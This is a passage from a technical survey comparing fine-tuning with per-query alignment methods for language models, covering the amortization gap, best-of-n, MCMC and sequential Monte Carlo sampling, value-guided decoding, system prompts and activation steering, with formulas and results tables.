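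Once the network can distinguish the prompts, the same weights can produce 0.985 on A and 0.142 on B, and the loss disappears. The loss therefore comes from treating different prompts alike, not from using one network for both, and a partial ability to distinguish them removes part of it. If there are many prompts of each kind and the network mistakes one in ten for the other kind, the lowest average loss it can achieve is 0.24 nats.

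Sometimes the prompt lacks the information needed to tell two cases apart, as when two people type the same words but want different things. A larger network cannot help here, for the same reason that Bayer and colleagues' encoders could not account for observations they never received. Searching at each query doesn't help either unless the reward model has the missing information.

The loss can be much higher on rare prompts. If B makes up only 1% of the training prompts, the best shared probability of complying rises to 0.984. The loss on B is then 1.85 nats, more than the 1.45 nats before any training, but the average loss is only 0.02 nats, so a developer who watches only the average would notice almost nothing wrong. Learning to recognize B would improve the training objective by at most 0.02 nats. A network with limited capacity can usually gain more by improving on common prompts,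 and B appears too rarely for even a network with spare capacity to learn to recognize it quickly.

### Does sharing always cost something?

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) gives this loss as one reason to align at each query. It argues that fine-tuning is expensive, is impossible when the weights are private, and builds in a single notion of what people prefer. It also argues, in one sentence and without measuring the loss, that amortizing over all prompts "necessarily sacrifices the quality of approximation for any individual prompt" in order to do well on average. Its alternative, QAlign, draws a sequence of responses to one prompt and approaches π* for that prompt as the computing budget grows.

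The word "necessarily" is too strong. Faria and Smith write the training objective as an average over prompts of the objective for each prompt. Maximizing an average requires a trade-off only if improving one term makes another worse. If some setting of the weights reproduces π* on every prompt, it maximizes all the terms at once. A network with unlimited capacity and training would therefore have no amortization gap.

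The claim is much more plausible for real networks. A network fitted to a single prompt might memorize the right adjustments, but one that serves all prompts has to compute them within a fixed amount of work per token, and some are hard to compute. To match π* exactly on the first step of a mathematical proof, for example, the network has to predict which first steps tend to lead to a correct proof. Some loss almost certainly remains on prompts like these, but it may be insignificant on others. A model that has learned to refuse blatantly harmful requests may already be close to the optimum on them.

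Sharing parameters across prompts can also improve individual answers when computing power is limited. What a network learns from one prompt can help it with another, and this benefit can outweigh the harm from compromising between prompts. Kim and colleagues' shared encoder, for example, beat a short search from a random start. A developer with only a few seconds per query may likewise fall far short of the best possible fit to a prompt. Faria and Smith's benchmark comparisons with DPO test complete systems, so they do not isolate the amortization gap.

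### Where the comparison with autoencoders fails

Four differences make the VAE measurements a poor guide to the size of the gap in a language model.

In a VAE, the family of distributions is separate from the shared network, and the encoder picks a member of the family by outputting a short list of numbers. A language model has no such list, and its weights both define the available distributions and perform the amortization. "The best answer for this prompt" could therefore mean the best result from refitting every weight, from training a small add-on, or from choosing freely among all distributions over responses. How much of the loss counts as approximation gap and how much as amortization gap depends on which definition is used. If any distribution is allowed, the approximation gap is zero by definition, and any loss that remains after full training belongs to the amortization gap.

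A VAE's posteriors also adapt to the encoder during training, whereas a fixed reward model and reference policy determine the target π* before training starts. This removes the mechanism behind Shu and colleagues' case for a weaker encoder, which depended on the encoder's limits shaping the decoder. In practice, as Faria and Smith note, large alignment projects generally alternate between training the policy and updating the reward model with new human preferences on the policy's outputs. The target then changes as the policy changes, but the updates are meant to track human judgment more accurately, and nothing pushes the target to become easier to fit.

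A third difference is that an encoder usually starts with random weights, while fine-tuning starts from a model that already answers many prompts reasonably well. Before training, the loss on a prompt is β·KL(π_ref‖π*), which was only 0.11 nats on prompt A in the example above. The gap therefore matters mainly on prompts where π* differs greatly from the reference policy.

Finally, the two fields have different alternatives to amortization. Gradient ascent can find the best member of the family for one image, whereas the usual alternative for one prompt is to sample responses. Sampling isn't limited to what the network can express, so with enough draws it could also remove the approximation gap, but with few draws it introduces other errors. The amortization gap therefore doesn't equal the improvement a developer would get by switching to a per-query method.

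### What experiments have measured

No published study appears to have measured the amortization gap of a fine-tuned language model directly. The closest measurements come from simulated robots and from small language models on short texts.

Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* that policy networks trained with a KL or entropy penalty are amortized in the same way as encoders. Their networks controlled simulated walking and hopping robots, taking in the robot's current state and outputting the mean and variance of each joint's next movement. To estimate the amortization gap, they took 100 random states and improved the means and variances for each by gradient ascent. The gaps were small relative to the objective and made a negligible difference to how well the trained robots performed.

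The gaps mattered more during training, because a robot with a poorer policy explored fewer of the valuable movements and so collected worse data. Marino and colleagues also trained a network that refined its output five times at each step, and it matched or beat the single-pass network on every task. PPO for language models might suffer in a similar way, since the policy learns from responses it has generated itself. But the gaps may not be as small for language models as they were for the robots, because a movement is a short list of continuous numbers and a response can run to hundreds of tokens. Their estimates of the gaps also relied on a learned model of each movement's value, which Marino and colleagues warn may be biased.

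*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) measured KL(π‖π*) for language models. This divergence is the full shortfall when β = 1. Calculating it requires log Z, which is hard to compute. Weighted samples give a lower bound on log Z, and adding one exact draw from π* gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are close, they give log Z accurately enough to calculate the divergence.

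Two of their tasks each used a single prompt. In one, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories had to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" in a way that a classifier would judge toxic. In the other, GPT-2 Medium had to continue "I bought this" as a one-star review. For both, the team could sample exactly from π* by generating many continuations and keeping each with the probability the classifier gave it.

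A third task required one network to handle many targets. The story model received an opening and ten later tokens and had to fill the 15-token gap between them. The researchers easily got exact draws from the target by letting the base model write 25 tokens, treating the last ten as given, and taking the first 15 as the draw. They averaged the results over 2,000 different sets of later tokens.

The table gives the shortfall in nats for PPO and for distributional policy gradient, which minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π*‖π).

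| Task | Targets per network | Tokens generated | PPO | Distributional policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic story | One | 20 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| One-star review | One | 10 | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| Filling a gap | Many | 15 | 19.37 | 13.27 |

The shared network's loss was more than ten times larger, but this increase is not the amortization gap. Writing text that leads into ten specified tokens is much harder than writing a bad review, and Zhao and colleagues did not refit the network to individual cases to see how much the loss would fall.

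Their figures put a lower limit on the loss from incomplete training. On the gap-filling task, both methods trained networks of the same design, one of which reached 13.27 nats. The best shared weights must do at least that well, so at least 6 of PPO's 19.37 nats came from incomplete training. On the review task, another training method got a network of the same design to 0.55 nats, which suggests that incomplete training also accounted for about half of PPO's loss there. These single-prompt results neither confirm nor refute the argument that the approximation gap is small, because nobody knows how low the loss could go with better training.

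A network shared across many targets may also need more capacity. Zhao and colleagues tried trainable networks of several sizes alongside the base model. The largest, a second full transformer with extra layers on top, was unnecessary in most settings but did materially better than the others on the gap-filling task. Either the difficulty of that task or its number of targets could explain the result.

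In principle, a researcher could measure the gap directly by copying the fine-tuned model, training the copy on one prompt until it stopped improving, and subtracting the original model's objective on that prompt from the copy's. Z(x) would not need to be estimated, because it is the same for both models and cancels. The difference would include the effect of incomplete training as well as the amortization gap, and continuing to train the original on all prompts would help separate the two. Each prompt would need its own training run, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Cremer and colleagues used only 100 images for their hardest dataset, and a similar number of prompts on a small model would give a first estimate.

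## Sampling and searching for each prompt

Per-query methods do not change the model's weights and instead apply their computation to its responses. Some draw many complete responses and choose among them, some repeatedly revise one response, and others steer a response while the model is still writing it.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n is the simplest of these methods. It samples n responses independently from the reference policy, so the sampling can run in parallel, and returns the response that the reward model scores highest. It doesn't need access to the language model's weights or token probabilities.

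Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out how likely this procedure is to return a particular response y. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, then

π_n(y|x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

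The first term is the chance that all n draws score no higher than y. Subtracting the second term removes the cases in which none of the draws is y. When each response is very unlikely, as with long texts, the result is close to n·F(y)^(n−1)·π_ref(y|x). With n = 16, a response at the top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely as under π_ref, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

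This also gives the distance from the reference policy. Write u for F(y), a response's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the reference policy, u is spread evenly over that scale. Best-of-n multiplies the probability at u by n·u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of that factor over best-of-n's own responses is log n − (n−1)/n. Many papers took this to be the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound:

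KL(π_n‖π_ref) ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

The bound is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.93 nats for n = 1,024. It is nearly exact when n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, but it can be far too high when the model has only a few distinct responses. The earlier policy that gives a courteous answer 10% of the time and a curt one otherwise is an example of the second case.

| n | Upper bound (nats) | Actual divergence (nats) | Probability of the courteous answer |
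|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 34% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.42 | 81% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.29 | 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.30 | almost 100% |

The last column also shows why extra samples do not bring best-of-n closer to π*. With β = 0.5, π* gives the courteous answer a probability of 45%. Best-of-n passes that figure somewhere between n = 4 and n = 16, and the probability keeps rising as n grows. Best-of-n also uses only the order of the scores, so the table would be the same whether the courteous answer scored a hundredth of a point higher or ten points higher, but π* would be very different in the two cases.

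Faria and Smith made this more precise. If rewards for a prompt roughly follow a bell curve, best-of-n approximates the target distribution with a β that falls as n rises. For a single bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, their formula gives a β of about 0.62 at n = 16 and 0.32 at n = 1,024. The approximation is rough because it matches the most common reward but not the spread. A developer who raises n to search more thoroughly therefore also weakens the influence of the reference policy, which is harmless with a perfect reward model but leads to over-optimization with a flawed one.

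Soft best-of-n also draws n responses, but it picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this variant. As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as β grows, it becomes a plain draw from the reference policy. β determines the target policy π*, and for a fixed β, a larger n brings the result closer to that target.

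### Why good responses must already be common

The soft version uses importance sampling: it draws responses from a distribution that is easy to sample, then weights them to correct for the mismatch with the target distribution. The weight of response i is exp(rᵢ/β) divided by the sum of that quantity over all n draws. The system can use these weights to select one response or to take a weighted majority vote. In the vote, it adds up the weights of all responses that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

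The importance weights can only redistribute probability among responses that the reference policy has produced. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed in a fairly general setting that accurate estimates need about exp(KL(π*‖π_ref)) draws, and that substantially fewer are not enough. A divergence of 5 nats therefore requires about 150 draws, 10 nats about 22,000, and 20 nats nearly 500 million. If π* puts all its weight on responses that the reference policy gives once in a million tries, the divergence is at least 13.8 nats and a sample of a thousand will almost certainly contain none of them. Importance sampling still returns an answer in that case, and the weights may show no sign of a problem because all the sampled responses are about equally poor.

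Rejection sampling faces the same obstacle, but it fails by taking too long. It draws a response and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward; otherwise it draws again. Every response it returns is an exact draw from π*. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that its running time scales with the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all responses. This is a measure of coverage, the probability that the reference policy already gives to good responses. In the courteous-answer example with β = 0.25, the ratio is 8.6, so the method needs 8.6 draws on average. If some response is a million times more likely under π* than under the reference policy, the method needs at least a million draws on average.

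Rejection sampling also requires a value for r_max, which a developer with a learned reward model may not know. A guess below the true maximum distorts the distribution. Any guess above it wastes draws, and with β = 0.25, guessing one point too high multiplies the expected number of draws by e⁴, or about 55.

### Revising one response again and again

Independent draws waste effort because each one starts from nothing. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods instead make a long series of small changes to one response, with a rule for accepting changes that makes the series settle into the desired distribution. QAlign, Faria and Smith's method, starts with an ordinary draw from the reference policy and then repeats these steps:

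1. Choose a position in the current response uniformly at random and delete everything from there on.
2. Let the reference policy write a new ending.
3. Score the whole new response and accept it with probability min(1, exp(Δr/β)·|old|/|new|), where Δr is the new reward minus the old one and the vertical bars stand for length in tokens.
4. If the new response fails, keep the old one and count it again.

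Suppose β = 1 and the current and proposed responses have the same length. QAlign always accepts a better response, and it accepts one that scores a point lower 37% of the time. Accepting some worse responses lets the chain leave a response that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

The acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which compares how probable the two responses are under the target:

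π*(new)/π*(old) = exp(Δr/β)·π_ref(new)/π_ref(old)

Z(x) cancels here, as it does in DPO, because both responses answer the same prompt. The algorithm then corrects for how easy each response is to reach from the other. Since the reference policy writes the new endings, it proposes the responses it favors more often, and this correction cancels the ratio π_ref(new)/π_ref(old). Only the length ratio remains, which arises because any given cutting point comes up more often in a short response than in a long one. QAlign can therefore run on a model with private weights, provided the company's interface lets a user supply the start of a response and ask for the rest.

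A cut at a random position keeps half the response on average. If all responses have N tokens, a first draw followed by T − 1 revisions takes about (T+1)·N/2 tokens, compared with T·N for T independent draws. For 1,024 responses of 500 tokens, that is roughly 256,000 tokens instead of 512,000. The model can also reuse stored computation for the part it keeps. But each revision starts from the result of the previous one, so a single QAlign chain must run its steps in sequence, while a data center with spare chips can produce 1,024 independent draws in about the time of one.

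A revised response is less useful than an independent one because it shares its opening with the response before it. Faria and Smith acknowledge that this limits how fast the chain explores. The opening matters for alignment because the first few words often determine whether a model refuses or complies. If the cut point is chosen uniformly at random, the chain rewrites a 500-token response from within its first five tokens only about once in a hundred steps.

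QAlign takes a majority vote on the answer across the whole series of responses it collects, so its final output isn't a single draw from π* either. For open-ended tasks, it picks the response that shares the most wording with the others. Selecting by agreement suits a mathematics problem better than a request for a poem, where an unusual response might be the best one.

### How close the chain gets

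In theory the chain converges to π* from any starting point, but convergence may take more steps than is practical. Karan and Du, whose *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) applies a similar algorithm to reasoning problems, warn that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially, and that long responses make this worse. To address this, they run the algorithm in stages, starting each stage from the result of the previous one.

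Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested whether this is enough. The target in this line of work is the power distribution, proportional to π_ref(y|x)^α with α above 1, which makes likely responses even more likely. It is a special case of π* in which the reward is proportional to the model's own log-probability for the response. Over 400 steps with a large α, the chain accepted new text almost only when it was more probable than the current text, and then got stuck. The acceptance rule had become almost deterministic because the log-probabilities of competing passages differed by tens of nats.

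Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned a model towards the same power distribution, and it matched that distribution much more closely than the samplers had. As with Kim and colleagues' short searches from a random start, limiting the computation for each query caused more error than sharing one network across all queries.

The failure doesn't carry over directly to QAlign, because Faria and Smith chose β so that the chain accepted about half of its proposals, which keeps it moving. But this means they chose the target distribution partly to suit the sampler. A developer who needs some responses to almost never appear would want a much smaller β, which would push QAlign towards the same kind of climbing.

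### Scoring a response before it is finished

All the methods so far generate a complete response before scoring it with the reward model. Predicting early on where a response is heading would save most of that work. The right score for an unfinished response is W, the average of exp(r/β) over its possible endings, which appeared earlier in the formula for the next-token probabilities of π*. Researchers call such a score a value function, and using it to choose tokens is sometimes called controlled decoding.

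In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c at random, and a string is acceptable only if it contains no c. A random string of 100 letters is acceptable with probability (2/3)^100, so rejection sampling on whole strings would need about 4 × 10^17 attempts on average. With the exact value function, the system rejects each c as soon as it appears, so it generates an average of 1.5 letters for each one it keeps, or 150 in all, and the result is an exact draw from the target. More generally, as *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) notes, exact values for every partial response reduce an intractable sampling problem to one that takes time proportional to the response's length.

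Exact values are almost never available, so value-guided methods usually estimate them with a network. To train it, developers have the reference policy finish many partial responses, record the reward of each, and fit the network to predict that reward from the partial response alone. Because the network uses one set of weights for every prompt and prefix, it is amortized in the same sense as a fine-tuned policy and has its own amortization gap. Value-guided methods are therefore only partly per-query, because they do new computation for each prompt but rely on a network trained beforehand.

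Using a value function weakens one practical advantage of aligning a model at each query. With best-of-n, a developer can change the values the system follows by switching to a different reward model. The value function, however, depends on the reward, β and the reference policy, so in principle changing any of them requires new training.

Small errors in the value function can also accumulate over a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues modify their example so that the estimate is slightly too high whenever a string ends in the letter a. If the error is 10%, the system picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, which is hard to notice in any one choice. Over 10,000 letters, it produces about 5,240 a's, nearly five standard deviations above the target distribution's average of 5,000. In a second example, the estimate lags one token behind, so it gives every candidate for the next token the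 same score and the guidance has no effect.

The late estimate is still useful because it shows whether the previous token was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, uses this by sometimes deleting the last token instead of adding another. It moves up and down the tree of partial responses, with probabilities set so that the complete responses it visits follow π* even when the value estimates for partial responses are imperfect. For a broad class of errors in these estimates, they prove that the resulting inaccuracy no longer grows with response length. VGB is slow, however, because the number of steps grows at least as fast as the square of the length and the steps must run one after another.

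### Many partial responses at once

Sequential Monte Carlo deals with bad guesses by keeping several partial responses alive. Zhao and colleagues use the version known as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, where "twist" is another word for the learned value function. It works on a population of K partial responses, called particles:

1. Extend each particle by one token.
2. Give each a weight equal to its value after the new token divided by its value before it.
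3. Draw K particles from this population in proportion to the weights, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones die out.
4. Repeat to the end, using the true exp(r/β) in place of the estimated value at the last token.
5. Return one of the finished responses, chosen by weight.

Step 2 applies when the reference policy proposes the tokens. Zhao and colleagues also use the twist to guide the proposals and correct the weights to match, which makes each particle more useful. Because the last weights come from the reward itself, a large enough population approaches π* even if the value function is poor. Controlled decoding with a single response doesn't correct for errors in the value function this way.

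How large is large enough? Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the error, measured as the largest difference in probability that the sampler and π* give to any set of responses. It is at most

√( H²·C·(D + 1) / K )

where H is the number of tokens and D measures how wrong the value function is. C is the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any single next token. This is coverage again, but for one token at a time, and it can be far more favorable than coverage of whole responses. A factor of 2 at each of 100 tokens can add up to a factor of 2^100 for the response. As a practical guide, though, the bound is very loose. With 500 tokens, C = 2 and perfect values, it asks for 50 million particles to guarantee an error below 0.1.

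Golowich and colleagues prove that standard sequential Monte Carlo can need a number of particles that grows with √H even when the value function is perfect, where controlled decoding needs only one. Adding a rejection step fixes this. When the value function is only approximate, they prove that no method of this kind works with a fixed number of particles at every length unless it looks ahead. However, the particles run in parallel, so running time grows with H instead of H².

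A small population of particles also tends to collapse into copies of a few ancestors. Talwar and colleagues tracked 64 particles in a power-distribution sampler with no learned value function. Within 64 tokens, most of the weight had moved to the equivalent of about eight particles, and by the end the whole population descended from six openings. A cruder procedure that periodically kept and copied the most probable partial responses largely reproduced the sampler's accuracy gains.

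On mathematics problems, a sample faithful to π* is not necessarily a good answer. Golowich and colleagues ran sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles and best-of-32 a hundred times each on every problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and sequential Monte Carlo did better on most problems. But a more accurate value function was not associated with higher accuracy on the problems, and the less accurate one often did better. So a theory based on distance from π* explains only part of why these methods work.

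### Searching a tree

Some methods search for the single best response instead of trying to match π*. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from Go programs. The prompt is the root of the tree, each node is a partial response, and each branch adds a short piece of text.

1. Starting at the root, move down to the most promising node that has no branches yet. The selection rule favors nodes with high scores and nodes that the search has seldom visited, with a bonus where the model is unsure how to continue.
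2. Pick several likely next tokens and let the model write a short continuation from each.
3. Score the new partial responses.
4. Pass the scores back up, so that each node takes the highest score found beneath it.

When the budget runs out, the system scores the complete responses again and returns the best.

The scores come from two small models, one aligned and one not. Following DPO's formula for the reward, a partial response scores well if the aligned model assigns it a much higher probability than the unaligned one does. In a summarization test, this kind of guidance raised the average reward of Llama3-8B's responses from 1.89 to 2.19. The tree search leaves the large model's weights unchanged, but the preferences that guide it still come from ordinary alignment training of a smaller model.

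Another drawback of taking the highest score at every node is that the search will favor any kind of text the small models overrate. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, even with exact values of the kind defined by W, an algorithm designed to maximize reward sometimes gets less reward than one designed to sample.

### Making guidance cheaper

Much of the work published in 2026 tries to reduce the computation that guidance requires. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from rejection sampling at each step of generation. That method needs a cap on the value function, and a single cap for all situations wastes most proposals, because the system rejects almost everything when even the best continuation is worth far less than the cap. Madhow and colleagues instead train a baseline that predicts, from the current partial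 output, how high the value is likely to go at the next step. The system accepts a proposal with probability min(1, exp(v − B)), where v is the logarithm of the estimated value and B is the baseline. The user sets how often v may exceed B, which trades accuracy for speed.

Their largest reductions in queries came on a toy problem with points in a plane, where only about one point in a thousand received any reward. The baselines needed 12.5 times fewer queries to the model than rejection sampling and 7 times fewer than best-of-n. The gains were smaller on LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter language model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA had to write a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, with a third of a point for each correct letter.

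| Method | Queries, relative to one plain response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.00 | 0.766 |
| Best-of-2 | 2.00 | 0.893 |
| Rejection sampling at each step | 12.60 | 0.923 |
| Learned baselines | 1.59 | 0.917 |

Best-of-n uses at least twice the compute of a plain response, so an option that uses 1.59 times as much is useful to a developer with a tight budget. That figure excludes the compute for training the value function and the baselines, which Madhow and colleagues describe as spent once and shared across later queries. In the toy problem, errors in the learned value function kept both the baselines and the rejection sampler, which uses far more compute, away from π*. Adding a best-of-3 search brought the output close to π*. The search at each query made up for errors in the trained value function, much as refinement did for the encoders in semi-amortized autoencoders.

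*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) reduces computation by leaving most tokens unsteered. At each position, the method computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out those probabilities are. It uses the value network only where the entropy exceeds about 1.0, equivalent to a choice among roughly three equally likely tokens. Results were best when the system steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering about 20% typically matched best-of-8 with around a quarter of the extra computation.

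Steering every token was often worse than steering only some. When the next word is nearly certain, usually because of grammar or sense, a noisy value estimate can do little good and may damage the text. The model's predictions were less certain on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, so the same uncertainty threshold led to more steering on harmful requests. However, the rule does not correct the model when it assigns high probability to a wrong token.

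The reward model that scored all of these responses belonged to the same series as the one that supervised the value network. The two may make similar errors, so the scores are weaker evidence than human ratings would be. Untuned Qwen3 models with 20% to 40% of their tokens steered matched or beat the developer's fine-tuned versions on most of the benchmarks. But even by these scores, steering could not make up for a weak reference policy. Untuned Llama 3 models caught up on safety but stayed behind on helpfulness and honesty, and Hu and colleagues attribute this gap to the untuned models' poor fluency.

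## Prompts and activation vectors

A system prompt or a steering vector avoids most of the repeated work of per-query methods, because a developer prepares it only once. This is a very simple form of amortization, since every query gets the same precomputed solution. But a system prompt's effect still depends heavily on the question that follows it, much more than a constant vector's effect does.

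### How a prompt acts on later tokens

A prompt influences the response through attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. In one attention head, the current token produces a list of numbers q, and each earlier token j supplies a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The head outputs a weighted average of the values:

o(q) = Σⱼ aⱼ(q)·vⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ(q), with aⱼ(q) = exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the length of the key. A system prompt adds terms to both sums, as do in-context examples, which are sample questions with good answers placed before the user's question. The added text never changes, but its weights depend on q, so an instruction about medical advice can matter a great deal when the user describes a symptom and hardly at all when the user wants a recipe.

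Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how much a steering prompt changes a model's activations at each token. They ran the model on the same response with and without the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. With a prompt that encouraged sycophancy, the difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

A prompt adds tokens to every query. With a 1,000-token system prompt and a 50-token question, the model reads 1,050 tokens, and over a million such questions the prompt adds a billion tokens. Because the system prompt comes first and never changes, an operator can compute its keys and values once and reuse them, which avoids most of the computation needed to read it. Each new token still attends to all 1,000 positions, though, and the prompt still takes up memory and room in the context window. Twenty in-context examples of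 200 tokens each would add another 4,000 tokens.

### Instructions over a long conversation

The denominator in the attention formula grows with every turn. If all tokens received equal weight, a 200-token system prompt would get 50% of the attention in a 400-token conversation and 2% in a 10,000-token one. Real attention is uneven, but *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that attention to the system prompt decayed strongly in conversations between two models that each had one. It proposed this decay as the cause of instruction drift, in which a model gradually stops following its instructions. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), that drift became significant within eight rounds, and later studies also found that compliance fell as conversations grew longer.

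Fading attention to the prompt is probably not the whole cause of drift. *DIAL* (2026) tested a trained method that steers every token at a constant strength. Over turns 2 to 10, the method still scored 0.65 points lower than when the same requests were asked alone. It was trained only on single-turn responses, and training on long contexts reduced the drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) questions whether the decline is steady and treats drift as a random process that stays within bounds.

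A developer can also repeat the instruction in every turn, which uses more tokens. In the *DIAL* experiments, combining this repetition with steering at every token preserved the requested concept best.

### Adding a vector to the activations

A steering vector changes the model's activations directly. As the model processes a token, each layer passes on a list of numbers, h, that represents the token in its context. To build a vector for some behaviour, a developer collects texts that show it and texts that don't, records h at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

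w = mean of h with the behaviour − mean of h without it

At run time, the system adds a multiple of this difference at that layer, usually for every token:

h′ = h + α·w

α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the behaviour. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built vectors from 72 texts of each kind and scaled them to length 1. For each concept they tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, choosing the best strength on half of the instructions and evaluating it on the other half.

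Steering has no effect if α is too small and degrades the text if α is too large. Wu and colleagues found that responses addressed the user's instruction less well as steering strength rose, whichever steering method they used. This is probably because h also carries information about grammar and topic, and adding a large constant vector overwhelms that information with a pattern the later layers weren't trained on.

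Steering fewer tokens can limit the damage. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or a span of five tokens starting there, across four models and five tasks. This often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, while reducing accuracy on general tests less. In one example, steering a single token led OLMo 3 7B to begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further intervention. However, a single token must be steered more strongly. To approximate the effect of steering many tokens at strength λ, Zhu and Zhu multiply λ by the total attention weight on those tokens and divide by the attention weight on the single token.

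### The same vector on different inputs

The earlier two-prompt example shows how rigid a constant vector can be. Matching the target distribution requires raising the log-odds of complying by 2 on the harmless prompt A and lowering them by 4 on the dangerous prompt B.

Suppose the first token decides between complying and refusing, and a developer adds a vector to the activations just before the linear step that turns them into token scores. This shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt. The best single shift is −1, which leaves the same average loss as a network that can't distinguish A from B. This network can distinguish them, and fine-tuned weights could use that distinction.

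A vector added at an earlier layer passes through nonlinear steps, so its effect on the output can vary from prompt to prompt. This variation is outside the developer's control and often unhelpful. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in many of the worst-affected datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the inputs.

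In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each covering one behaviour. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, measuring how far the model's score for the desired answer moved relative to the other answer. The score moved the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

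Much of this was predictable from the training examples. Each example gives a difference between the activations for the desired and undesired answers. When these differences pointed in similar directions, their average vector had a larger effect and fewer reversals, so a developer can check for likely problems before deployment. The evidence comes from one older model and one-token answers, and a small move in the wrong direction may not change the answer.

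In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), activation vectors sometimes matched or beat prompts on broad targets, such as a general trait, but fell well behind as targets became more specific. Prompts worked about equally well at every level of detail.

### Letting the change depend on the prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte made steering more flexible by training a small gate that sets the strength for each token:

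h′ = h + α·g(h)·z, with g(h) = max(0, u·h + b)

They trained the direction z and the gate's parameters u and b to reproduce the changes in activations that a steering prompt causes. On Llama-3.2-3B, they compared methods on three traits (evil, sycophancy and making up facts) at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. A constant difference-of-means vector at one layer scored 28.9 out of 100 for expressing the trait, and a gated one scored 66.8. Gated vectors at every layer scored 92.5, slightly above the prompt's 91.5. But constant vectors trained the same way at every layer scored 95.8, so the gate was not necessary for a high score.

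Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, choose what to change from the prompt itself. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or models can often give these features rough labels, such as "polite opening phrases". Before deployment, DSPA goes through recorded preferences and builds a table linking features of prompts to features that occur more often in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. For a new prompt it then takes these steps:

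1. Find the 32 features active on the largest share of the prompt's tokens.
2. Add up their rows in the table to get a score for each response feature.
3. Select the 16 response features with the lowest scores, which are the ones most associated with rejected responses.
4. During generation, weaken any of these features that is active on the current token, and leave the rest alone.

The system does no search, because the table already holds the result of the heavy computation. Wedgwood and colleagues compared DSPA with alternatives on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. GPT-4o was the judge, and higher scores are better.

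| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.12 |
| Prompt | 3.84 | 4.60 | 3.88 |
| Constant vector | 4.32 | 4.36 | 4.48 |
| Same sparse features for every prompt | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.24 |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 5.02 | 4.86 |
| DPO | 4.36 | 5.05 | 5.52 |

Choosing which features to edit for each prompt improved all three models, while editing the same ones every time made them worse. DSPA roughly matched DPO on the Gemma models and fell well short on Qwen, although Wedgwood and colleagues tuned DPO only lightly. On a second benchmark, DSPA left Gemma-2-9B slightly below its starting point. DSPA took much less compute to prepare. DPO on Qwen took nearly 12 hours on four chips, while building DSPA's table took about a fifteenth of that time on one chip, or roughly a sixtieth of the chip time.

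These gains may have more to do with style than with values. Among the 50 features that DSPA most tended to weaken, GPT-5-mini classified 34 as managing the flow of conversation, compared with 15 of 50 random features. Only one of the features that DSPA most often changed was directly about safety.

Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, vary the strength of a written instruction instead. Their system first generates a response and has GPT-4.1 score it. It then generates again, computing the next token's probability with the instruction (P₂) and without it (P₁), and combines them:

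log P = log P₂ + k·a·(log P₂ − log P₁)

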